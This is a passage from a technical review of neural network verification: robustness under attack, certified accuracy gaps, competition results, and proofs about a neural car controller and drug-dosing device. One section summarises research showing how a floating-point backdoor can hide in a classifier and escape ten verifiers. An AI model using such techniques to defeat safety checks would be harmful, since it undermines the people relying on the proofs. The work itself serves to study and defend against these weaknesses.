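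The largest difference, for the sum of five images, is weak evidence about robustness because the neural model had not learned the task. Counting is a fairer test because, with five images, the two kinds of model have nearly the same ordinary accuracy. The Scallop models are at least 22 points more accurate under attack. They also did better under attack when Richards and colleagues repeated the three-image counting task with a quarter of the training data. Both kinds of model had an ordinary accuracy of 97.8%, but their accuracy under attack was 90.5% with Scallop and 86.1% without.

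If each image independently had a 97% chance of being read correctly under attack, accuracy would be 94.1% for two images, 91.3% for three and 85.9% for five. Scallop's results almost exactly match these figures, so the attack seems to succeed only by making the network misread a digit. The same calculation for the neural model gives 95.1% per image with two images and 92.8% with three. Its learned addition appears to be a second weakness that worsens as images are added.

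High accuracy under attack does not carry over to changes outside the perturbation set. Richards and colleagues also tested the digit models on images with 15 ordinary kinds of damage, such as fog, blur and rotation. Fog and rotation change many pixels by far more than 0.03. By the same conversion, one Scallop model for sums of five images (k = 3) was 86.3% accurate under attack but only 50.2% accurate on the damaged images.

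### Shortcuts made models easier to attack

For Pathfinder, the Scallop models predict which pixels contain dots and which neighbouring pixels are connected. The symbolic program then works out whether a path joins the dots. When Richards and colleagues plotted these predictions, they found that the models encoded the answer by switching a single dot on or off in the same region of every image, instead of tracing paths.

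This shortcut hardly affected ordinary accuracy, which was about 73% with or without Scallop. But under an attack of only ten steps, the Scallop models were right on at most 2.1% of images, compared with 20.8% for the neural model. A plausible reason is that the attacker had to change just one predicted dot instead of breaking or completing a whole path.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. Richards and colleagues had no Scallop model that solved Pathfinder without the shortcut, so they could not test how much difference the shortcut made. Scallop models also did worse than neural ones on leaves and speech, where the study does not report a shortcut. Still, the plots revealed a fault that could not be seen from ordinary accuracy, and such plots are possible only because the program's intermediate predictions are readable.

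All the accuracy figures under attack are upper limits on true robust accuracy. Scallop may also make gradient-based attacks less effective, because it keeps only k derivations and the gradient contains no information about the rest. Richards and colleagues found almost no change in the success rate when they reduced k to 1 at test time, which is some evidence that this was not a serious problem. An attack without gradients would have been a more direct check, but they do not report one.

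### A direct comparison is missing

Richards and colleagues report no certificates, so their study cannot show how many of the surviving inputs are robust. Yang and Chaudhuri's main results give a provably safe portion for each program, but they use 100 random runs for each training method instead of an attack. Manginas and colleagues' driving experiment does not include an attack either. Nobody can yet calculate the undecided gap for these programs.

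The two most comparable results are for adding five digits. Manginas and colleagues used intervals to certify 76.67% of their test examples at ε = 0.001. Richards and colleagues' Scallop models were about 86% accurate under attack at ε = 0.03, a budget 30 times as large if both studies used the same pixel scale. The two studies trained different networks, and one may be more robust than the other, so we can't conclude from these results that the interval bounds are extremely loose.

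The missing comparison would take little computation for Yang and Chaudhuri's programs. Their thermostat has one input, whose range is divided into 10,000 boxes, and the verifier fails on about 1% of them after the program is trained with DSE. Testing a thousand starting temperatures in each failed box would take about 100,000 short runs. Any unsafe run would reveal a real fault in the program. If no run were unsafe, loose bounds would become the more likely explanation for the verifier's failures.

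### How large is the gap for single networks?

Researchers know more about the gap for single networks. Ladner and colleagues report separate results for each of the six easy-to-certify image classifiers mentioned earlier. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. If it found a violation whenever it neither certified an image nor ran out of time, then adding the timeouts to the certified accuracy gives an upper limit on true robust accuracy:

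| Images and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit on true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
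| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The last column corresponds to accuracy under attack, with the verifier's own search for violations as the attack.

At ε = 8/255, certified accuracy is just over one percentage point below its upper limit, so better verifiers could raise it very little for these two networks. The upper limit is about 20 points below ordinary accuracy because, for that share of images, the verifier found an altered version that the network misclassifies.

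At ε = 2/255, the gap is too large to tell which of the two networks is more robust. The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wide network has the higher upper limit. Choosing by certified accuracy alone favours the network that is easier to verify. This is reasonable for someone who needs proofs, but it does not show which network fails less often.

Closing the gap by running the verifier for longer takes a lot of computing. The runs that timed out on the six networks alone used about 35 days of running time without reaching a result. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for networks that take little computation to verify instead of allowing ever longer time limits.

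Networks trained only to resist attacks score higher under attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. This figure and the certified accuracy of 35.49% describe different networks, so the 15-point difference between them does not measure the undecided gap. The certified network, reported by Ladner and colleagues, has a true robust accuracy of at most 36.83%. The other network has no certificates, so its true robust accuracy could be anything up to 50.45%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* notes that networks trained against attacks often do worse against stronger or adaptive ones.

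### What the 2026 competition left undecided

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 contained 3,373 verification problems. α,β-CROWN, the winner, solved 94% of them. These are its results overall and on five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Problems | Proved | Violation found | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole regular track | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |
| Certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
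| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 14 | 45 | 1 |

One of the 209 unsolved problems, in SoundnessBench, is a result that the organisers judged incorrect. The other 208 are undecided.

Verifiers proved 59% of the problems, but this is not a certified accuracy, because the people who proposed the benchmarks chose the problems. One sentence-classification benchmark supplied 1,080 of the problems and more than half of the violations. The certified-training benchmark deliberately includes many problems that took a long time to verify or had already timed out, so its 22 undecided problems out of 60 don't show how often verifiers fail on ordinary test images.

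The traffic-sign networks resemble a program with many branches. They round many internal values to -1 or 1, so a small input change usually has no effect unless it flips one of those values. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 problems. α,β-CROWN found 36 violations, the runner-up Vibecheck found 22, and PyRAT, which came third, found one. Uninformative gradients may partly explain this spread, although Ladner and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

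The vision-transformer benchmark consists almost entirely of inputs from the undecided gap. It excludes images on which a PGD attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts succeeded, as well as images that a simple verifier could easily certify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200 problems, so at least 61.5% of these images were robust and the simple verifier's bounds had been too loose to certify them. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. If those proofs are correct, loose bounds explain the entire gap. But the organisers counted ten of ACT's results on other benchmarks as incorrect, and this benchmark has so few known violations that it is poorly suited to exposing false proofs.

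Some SoundnessBench problems contain violations deliberately built to be hard for PGD and similar attacks to find. α,β-CROWN found violations in 45 of the 60 problems, while PyRAT found them in only seven. An evaluator who relied on a standard attack could have counted many of these 45 as robust.

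## Can a whole program be proved safe, and can the proof be trusted?

A certified fraction below 100% leaves some inputs without a guarantee. For a drug pump or an aircraft controller, people may instead want a single theorem that no permitted run is unsafe. Researchers have proved such theorems for small systems, but each proof relies on several tools and assumptions, any of which can fail.

### One query for the whole program

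The most direct method translates the network, the code around it and the opposite of the property into one set of constraints. A solver then searches for values that satisfy all of them. For the small program with the network 0.4x and a starting range of [3, 5], the constraints are:

```
3 ≤ x ≤ 5
y = 0.4x
(y ≤ 1 and z = x + 10) or (y > 1 and z = x - 5)
z > 1
```

The last line encodes a violation. No values satisfy all four lines, so the program is safe on this range. With the range [-5, 5], the solver could return x = 0, y = 0 and z = 10, which is a counterexample.

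In the verification query, if statements and ReLUs each become an "or". *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) expresses a ReLU with input s and output r as "s ≤ 0 and r = 0, or s ≥ 0 and r = s". A network with N ReLUs therefore has up to 2^N combinations of cases. If a loop calls the network 20 times, the query contains 20 copies of it and up to 2^(20N) combinations, not counting the branches in the code.

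Xie and colleagues (2022) use this kind of translation and also allow a second network inside the property, for example to detect whether an image shows a stop sign. This allows properties that nobody can write as a formula, but the proof is then only as reliable as the second network. Christakis and colleagues (2021) connect an analyser for ordinary programs to one for neural networks, and the two exchange bounds wherever the program calls the network. This avoids the single large query.

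### Vehicle and the embedding gap

Solvers for neural networks can't easily handle differential equations or claims about unlimited time. Proof assistants, which check every step of a mathematical argument, can handle both, but they work poorly on large networks. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and others are developing Vehicle, a language that lets users verify the network with a solver and the rest of the program with a proof assistant.

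Komendantskaya divides the proof into three statements about the program s(u ∘ f ∘ e), where e turns real quantities into the network's inputs and u turns its outputs back:

1. The network f has a property Ξ.
2. If any network g has property Ξ, then u ∘ g ∘ e has a property Φ, stated in meaningful quantities.
3. If any component h has property Φ, then the whole program s(h) is safe.

The second statement bridges what Vehicle's developers call the embedding gap, the difference between the quantities people care about and the numbers the network receives. In the crosswind example, the network had to satisfy

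-1.25 < output + 2r₁ - r₂ < 1.25

for current and previous sensor readings r₁ and r₂ between -3.25 and 3.25. In the code that Daggitt and colleagues publish, the network receives (r + 4)/8 instead of r. Its raw inputs a₁ and a₂ therefore lie between about 0.094 and 0.906, and substituting r = 8a - 4 turns the condition into

-1.25 < f(a₁, a₂) + 16a₁ - 8a₂ - 4 < 1.25

The solver needs the second form, but readers would find it hard to tell from that form that the property concerns a car, and someone writing it by hand could easily get the scaling wrong. With Vehicle, the user writes the first form and the compiler produces the query.

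Vehicle sends the network property to the solver Marabou and exports it to Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL or Imandra, which are proof assistants. It can also turn the property into a training loss. Daggitt and colleagues proved the car safe in all four proof assistants. Their inductive proof covers unlimited time. They note that automatic reachability tools rarely go beyond a few hundred time steps.

In place of the network, the proof assistant receives a function without a definition and an assumption that this function has the property Marabou checked. Daggitt and colleagues argue that representing the network itself would be impractical, because PyTorch's format has about 3,500 operators and earlier attempts to represent trained networks in proof assistants supported only three operators.

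### A dosing device, from property to theorem

Daggitt and colleagues' larger case study is a device that gives repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose based on the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit, set to 30 in the published settings.

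**The model of the body.** A single dose D produces, after time t, the concentration

C(D, t) = D·k_a / (V(k_a - k_e)) × (e^(-k_e·t) - e^(-k_a·t))

where k_a and k_e are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the blood volume. With the published values of 4.5, 3.5 and 10, the concentration peaks at t = ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a - k_e), which is about 0.25, and the peak is about 0.0415D.

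**The property of the network.** Whenever the device gives a dose, the current concentration plus the new dose's peak must be at most 30:

concentration + 0.0415 × dose ≤ 30

For example, if the concentration is 20, the network may give a dose of at most about 240. The exact peak involves exponentials that Vehicle's solver cannot handle, so the specification uses slightly rounded bounds, which Rocq proves correct.

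Daggitt and colleagues used Vehicle to train a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons to meet the specification. Marabou then proved that the network meets it for concentrations from 0 to 30, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 degrees, ages from 18 to 89, and similar ranges for the other two inputs.

The Rocq proof about the whole device is by induction on the number of doses. The induction step assumes that the concentration has stayed within the limit until the next dose. After that dose, the contributions of all earlier doses only fall, because the device waits at least until each dose has peaked before giving another. The total therefore cannot exceed the concentration at the moment of dosing plus the new dose's peak, and the network property keeps that sum at or below 30. The proof takes about 1,200 lines.

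The theorem assumes that the patient's body follows the formula with known constants, that the device has the exact concentration and gives every dose on schedule, and that the other inputs stay within the verified ranges. All arithmetic is on ideal real numbers. Rocq checks the induction but takes the network property as an axiom, so the theorem also depends on Marabou's result and Vehicle's translation being correct.

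### Two mismatches in the published files

Daggitt and colleagues think Vehicle and a proof assistant are unlikely to interpret a specification differently, because Vehicle is a deliberately small language. But the generated files in their appendix contain two discrepancies of the kind that could undermine a proof.

In the car example, the Agda and Rocq files scale the sensor readings differently. The Agda file adds 4 to a reading and then divides by 8. The Rocq file, as printed in the appendix, has no brackets around the addition, so by the usual order of operations it adds 4/8 to the reading. A reading of 3.25 becomes 0.906 in Agda and 3.75 in Rocq. If the working file has the same error, the Rocq axiom describes a controller that Marabou never checked. Rocq cannot detect this because it has no definition of the network to compare with the axiom.

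In the dosing example, the axioms for concentrations between 29.7 and 30 state only that the dose is above zero and below 0.001. If the concentration is exactly 30, any positive dose takes it over the limit. The excess is at most about 0.00004, which is medically unimportant, but it means these axioms do not imply the condition the safety theorem needs. The specification in the main text does imply it. Daggitt and colleagues explain that they had to adapt the specification because of Marabou's limitations with strict inequalities.

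### Real hardware does not use ideal numbers

Computers store most network values as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. The usual 32-bit format can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, but not 2²⁴ + 1. A computer working from left to right therefore calculates 2²⁴ + 1 - 2²⁴ as 0, and 2²⁴ - 2²⁴ + 1 as 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both give 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this effect to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. They added a neuron that computes such a sum and connected it so that one result leaves the network unchanged and the other makes it give wrong answers. One version of the classifier was right on 98.11% of test images with 64-bit arithmetic and on 0.11% with 32-bit arithmetic.

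Even the number of images processed at once can make this difference, because it changes the order in which the software adds numbers. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, another version was 0.11% accurate when given one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when given ten.

Szász and colleagues then tested ten verifier set-ups on their networks, including versions of DeepPoly and β-CROWN. All ten missed both the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest backdoor that depends on the order of addition. The order-of-addition result is more theoretical, because none of the eight environments they tested triggered that backdoor.

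The results show that someone with access to the weights can make a correct proof about the ideal network worthless for the network that runs. They do not show how often ordinary networks are affected, because these networks were built to deceive. Earlier, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found inputs showing that numerical error inside two verifiers made them unsound.

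Rounding bounds outwards, the standard remedy, is not enough here. The rounded bounds contain the ideal result, but the deployed network may add the same numbers in a different order and get a result outside them. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are safe if the deployed system always uses one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. The certificate then applies only to that configuration, so a new graphics processor, software library or batch size could invalidate it.

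Another remedy is to use networks for which rounding never occurs. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that 32-bit arithmetic is exact, whatever the order of addition, if the absolute values of the terms in each sum add up to at most 2²⁴, measured in units of the smallest step in that layer. The backdoor neuron above fails this test because its total is more than 2²⁵.

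Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of 15 small networks, each in about a minute or less. A language model had written the weights directly from a specification. Most of these networks have weights that are small integers or short binary fractions, unlike the weights that training usually produces. The guarantee fails under several common settings that speed up computation, such as 16-bit arithmetic.

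For whole programs, allowing for a bounded error is often simpler than eliminating it. If the crosswind car's hardware computes the network's output with an error of at most 0.001, it is enough to verify the ideal network with limits of ±1.249 instead of ±1.25. Someone still has to prove the 0.001 bound, and the rest of the software needs a similar allowance.

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) builds such allowances into proofs about complete neural-controlled systems over unlimited time. It models the system as a game in which one player chooses the control actions and an opponent disturbs the sensors, the actuators and the computation. The proof must show that the system stays safe whatever the opponent does within its limits. The allowances make safety harder to prove, because a controller that is only just safe with ideal numbers can no longer be proved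 safe.

### Proofs that a simple program can check

Verifiers are large programs with bugs, as the incorrect results in the 2026 competition suggest. Komendantskaya notes that proving a mature verifier correct would be nearly infeasible. A more practical approach is to have the verifier output a proof that a much smaller program can check.

For linear constraints, that record can be a short list of multipliers. In the small program on [3, 5], the solver has to rule out a violation in each branch. In the second branch, z = x - 5, and a violation would require z to be at least 1:

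| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| x ≤ 5 | 1 |
| z - x ≤ -5 | 1 |
| -z ≤ -1 | 1 |
| Sum: 0 ≤ -1 | |

The variables cancel and leave a false statement, so no values can satisfy all three constraints. The program cannot enter the first branch at all:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| -x ≤ -3 | 0.4 |
| 0.4x - y ≤ 0 | 1 |
| y ≤ 1 | 1 |
| Sum: 0 ≤ -0.2 | |

Together, the two tables prove that the program is safe for every x in [3, 5]. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them only requires confirming that none is negative, that the variables cancel, and that the number left on the right is below zero. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints contradict each other. Gokavarapu's checker uses exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect the result.

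Marabou can produce a proof of this kind, with a tree that records how it divided the problem into cases. The original checker for these proofs was written in C++ and could have contained bugs or rounding errors. Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote a new checker in Imandra, which supports exact arithmetic, and proved it correct there. Komendantskaya calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

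The main drawback is the size of the proofs. Each case needs its own multipliers, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Gokavarapu shows that a single contradiction among constraints on d variables can be proved with at most d + 1 multipliers, which keeps each entry short but does not reduce the number of cases.

The dosing theorem does not yet use this work. Daggitt and colleagues plan to import Marabou's proofs into the proof assistants, but for now their theorems depend on the solver being correct. Even a checked proof would cover only the ideal network, so the floating-point problem would remain.

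### Verifying one network and running another

Developers usually export a trained network to ONNX or a similar format before they verify it. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the exported version can differ from the original. Some exporters run the model once and record the operations, so they can miss branches that this run did not take. Versions of the format can also define operations differently, and a mistake in padding or input order can change the result without an error message.

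The small program shows how serious a missing branch could be. If an exporter recorded a run that started at x = 3, it would save only the instruction z = x - 5. A verifier would then correctly prove that this instruction keeps z at most 0 for every x in [-5, 5], although the real program is unsafe on three quarters of that range.

Vehicle offers partial protection. When Marabou has verified a network file, Vehicle stores a hash of it, a short code that changes if the file changes. The Agda and Rocq versions can use the hash to detect whether someone has replaced the network since the proof. But they can't use it to check whether the software that runs the file interprets it the same way Marabou does.

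TorchLean, George and colleagues' system, deals with the problem by using a single definition of the network. The developer writes or imports the network in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Lean turns it into a graph of basic operations with exact mathematical meanings. The same graph can work on real numbers for proofs, 32-bit numbers for running the network, and intervals for computing bounds. TorchLean also checks certificates from outside verifiers against this graph.

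Vehicle takes the opposite approach, keeping the network out of the proof assistant because of its size and complexity. TorchLean's developers have to define every operation in Lean, and a network that uses an unsupported operation cannot benefit. To run at a useful speed, TorchLean also calls ordinary GPU code, which George and colleagues explicitly leave unverified. A gap therefore remains between proof and execution, although it is smaller and easier to locate.

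George and colleagues tested TorchLean on robustness and on safety examples from control. The shared graph has no loops, so a proof about a complete control system would also need Lean definitions of the control loop and the physical world.

### A correct proof about the wrong patient

The dosing theorem is true of the formula for the body, but a patient may not follow that formula. Suppose a patient's kidneys work poorly and the elimination rate is 1 instead of 3.5. With no drug in the blood, the verified property allows a dose of about 720. At this patient's elimination rate, the formula gives a peak of 0.065 × 720, or about 47, which is above the limit of 30. The proof is valid, but it assumes an elimination rate that is wrong for this patient.

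Daggitt and colleagues' Rocq proof works for any two different positive rates, so a hospital could in principle enter each patient's values and verify the network again. Someone would have to measure those values and notice if they changed during treatment. Verifying again would also not help if the single-volume model is too simple for the patient, although more detailed models exist.

A safer alternative is to prove the property for a range of conditions, as the car example does for wind and sensor error. Wider ranges make the theorem more useful but harder to prove. If the environment is random, it may be impossible to rule out every failure. For aircraft collision avoidance, *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses a network verifier to find all the actions the controller might take, then calculates a guarantee on the probability of staying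 safe. This guarantee covers the complete loop of controller and aircraft, but it depends on how accurately the model describes the random behavior.

None of the formal tools above can confirm that an environment model is right. Confirming this requires measurements of the real system and a monitor that switches to a backup controller when the measurements no longer fit the model.

### Proving the wrong property

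A proof can also succeed because the property is too weak. The dosing specification doesn't require the drug to work, so a network that always gave a dose of 0.0001 would satisfy it and leave the patient's infection untreated. The driving rules of Manginas and colleagues had the same weakness, since a car that always brakes satisfies them.

The dosing theorem also has a less obvious gap. The total concentration it limits includes only the doses the device has given, not any drug that was already in the blood, even though that starting concentration influences the size of the first dose. With the published constants, the difference quickly becomes small because the body eliminates almost all of the old drug before the second dose. It could matter much more for a drug that stays in the body for days.

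*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* criticises hand-written network properties because they ignore how the system behaves over time. ACAS Xu's rule about turning away from intruders was one such property. Vehicle's method avoids this problem for the network because the designer starts from a safety property of the whole system and must prove that the network property is enough to guarantee it, though nothing proves that the safety property itself is what people want.

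An easy way to test a specification is to check it against obviously bad programs, such as a pump that delivers almost no drug or a car that never moves. If these programs satisfy the specification, it needs another requirement. For the pump, this could be a minimum drug concentration after a certain number of doses. Proving it would require a new network property and a new induction.
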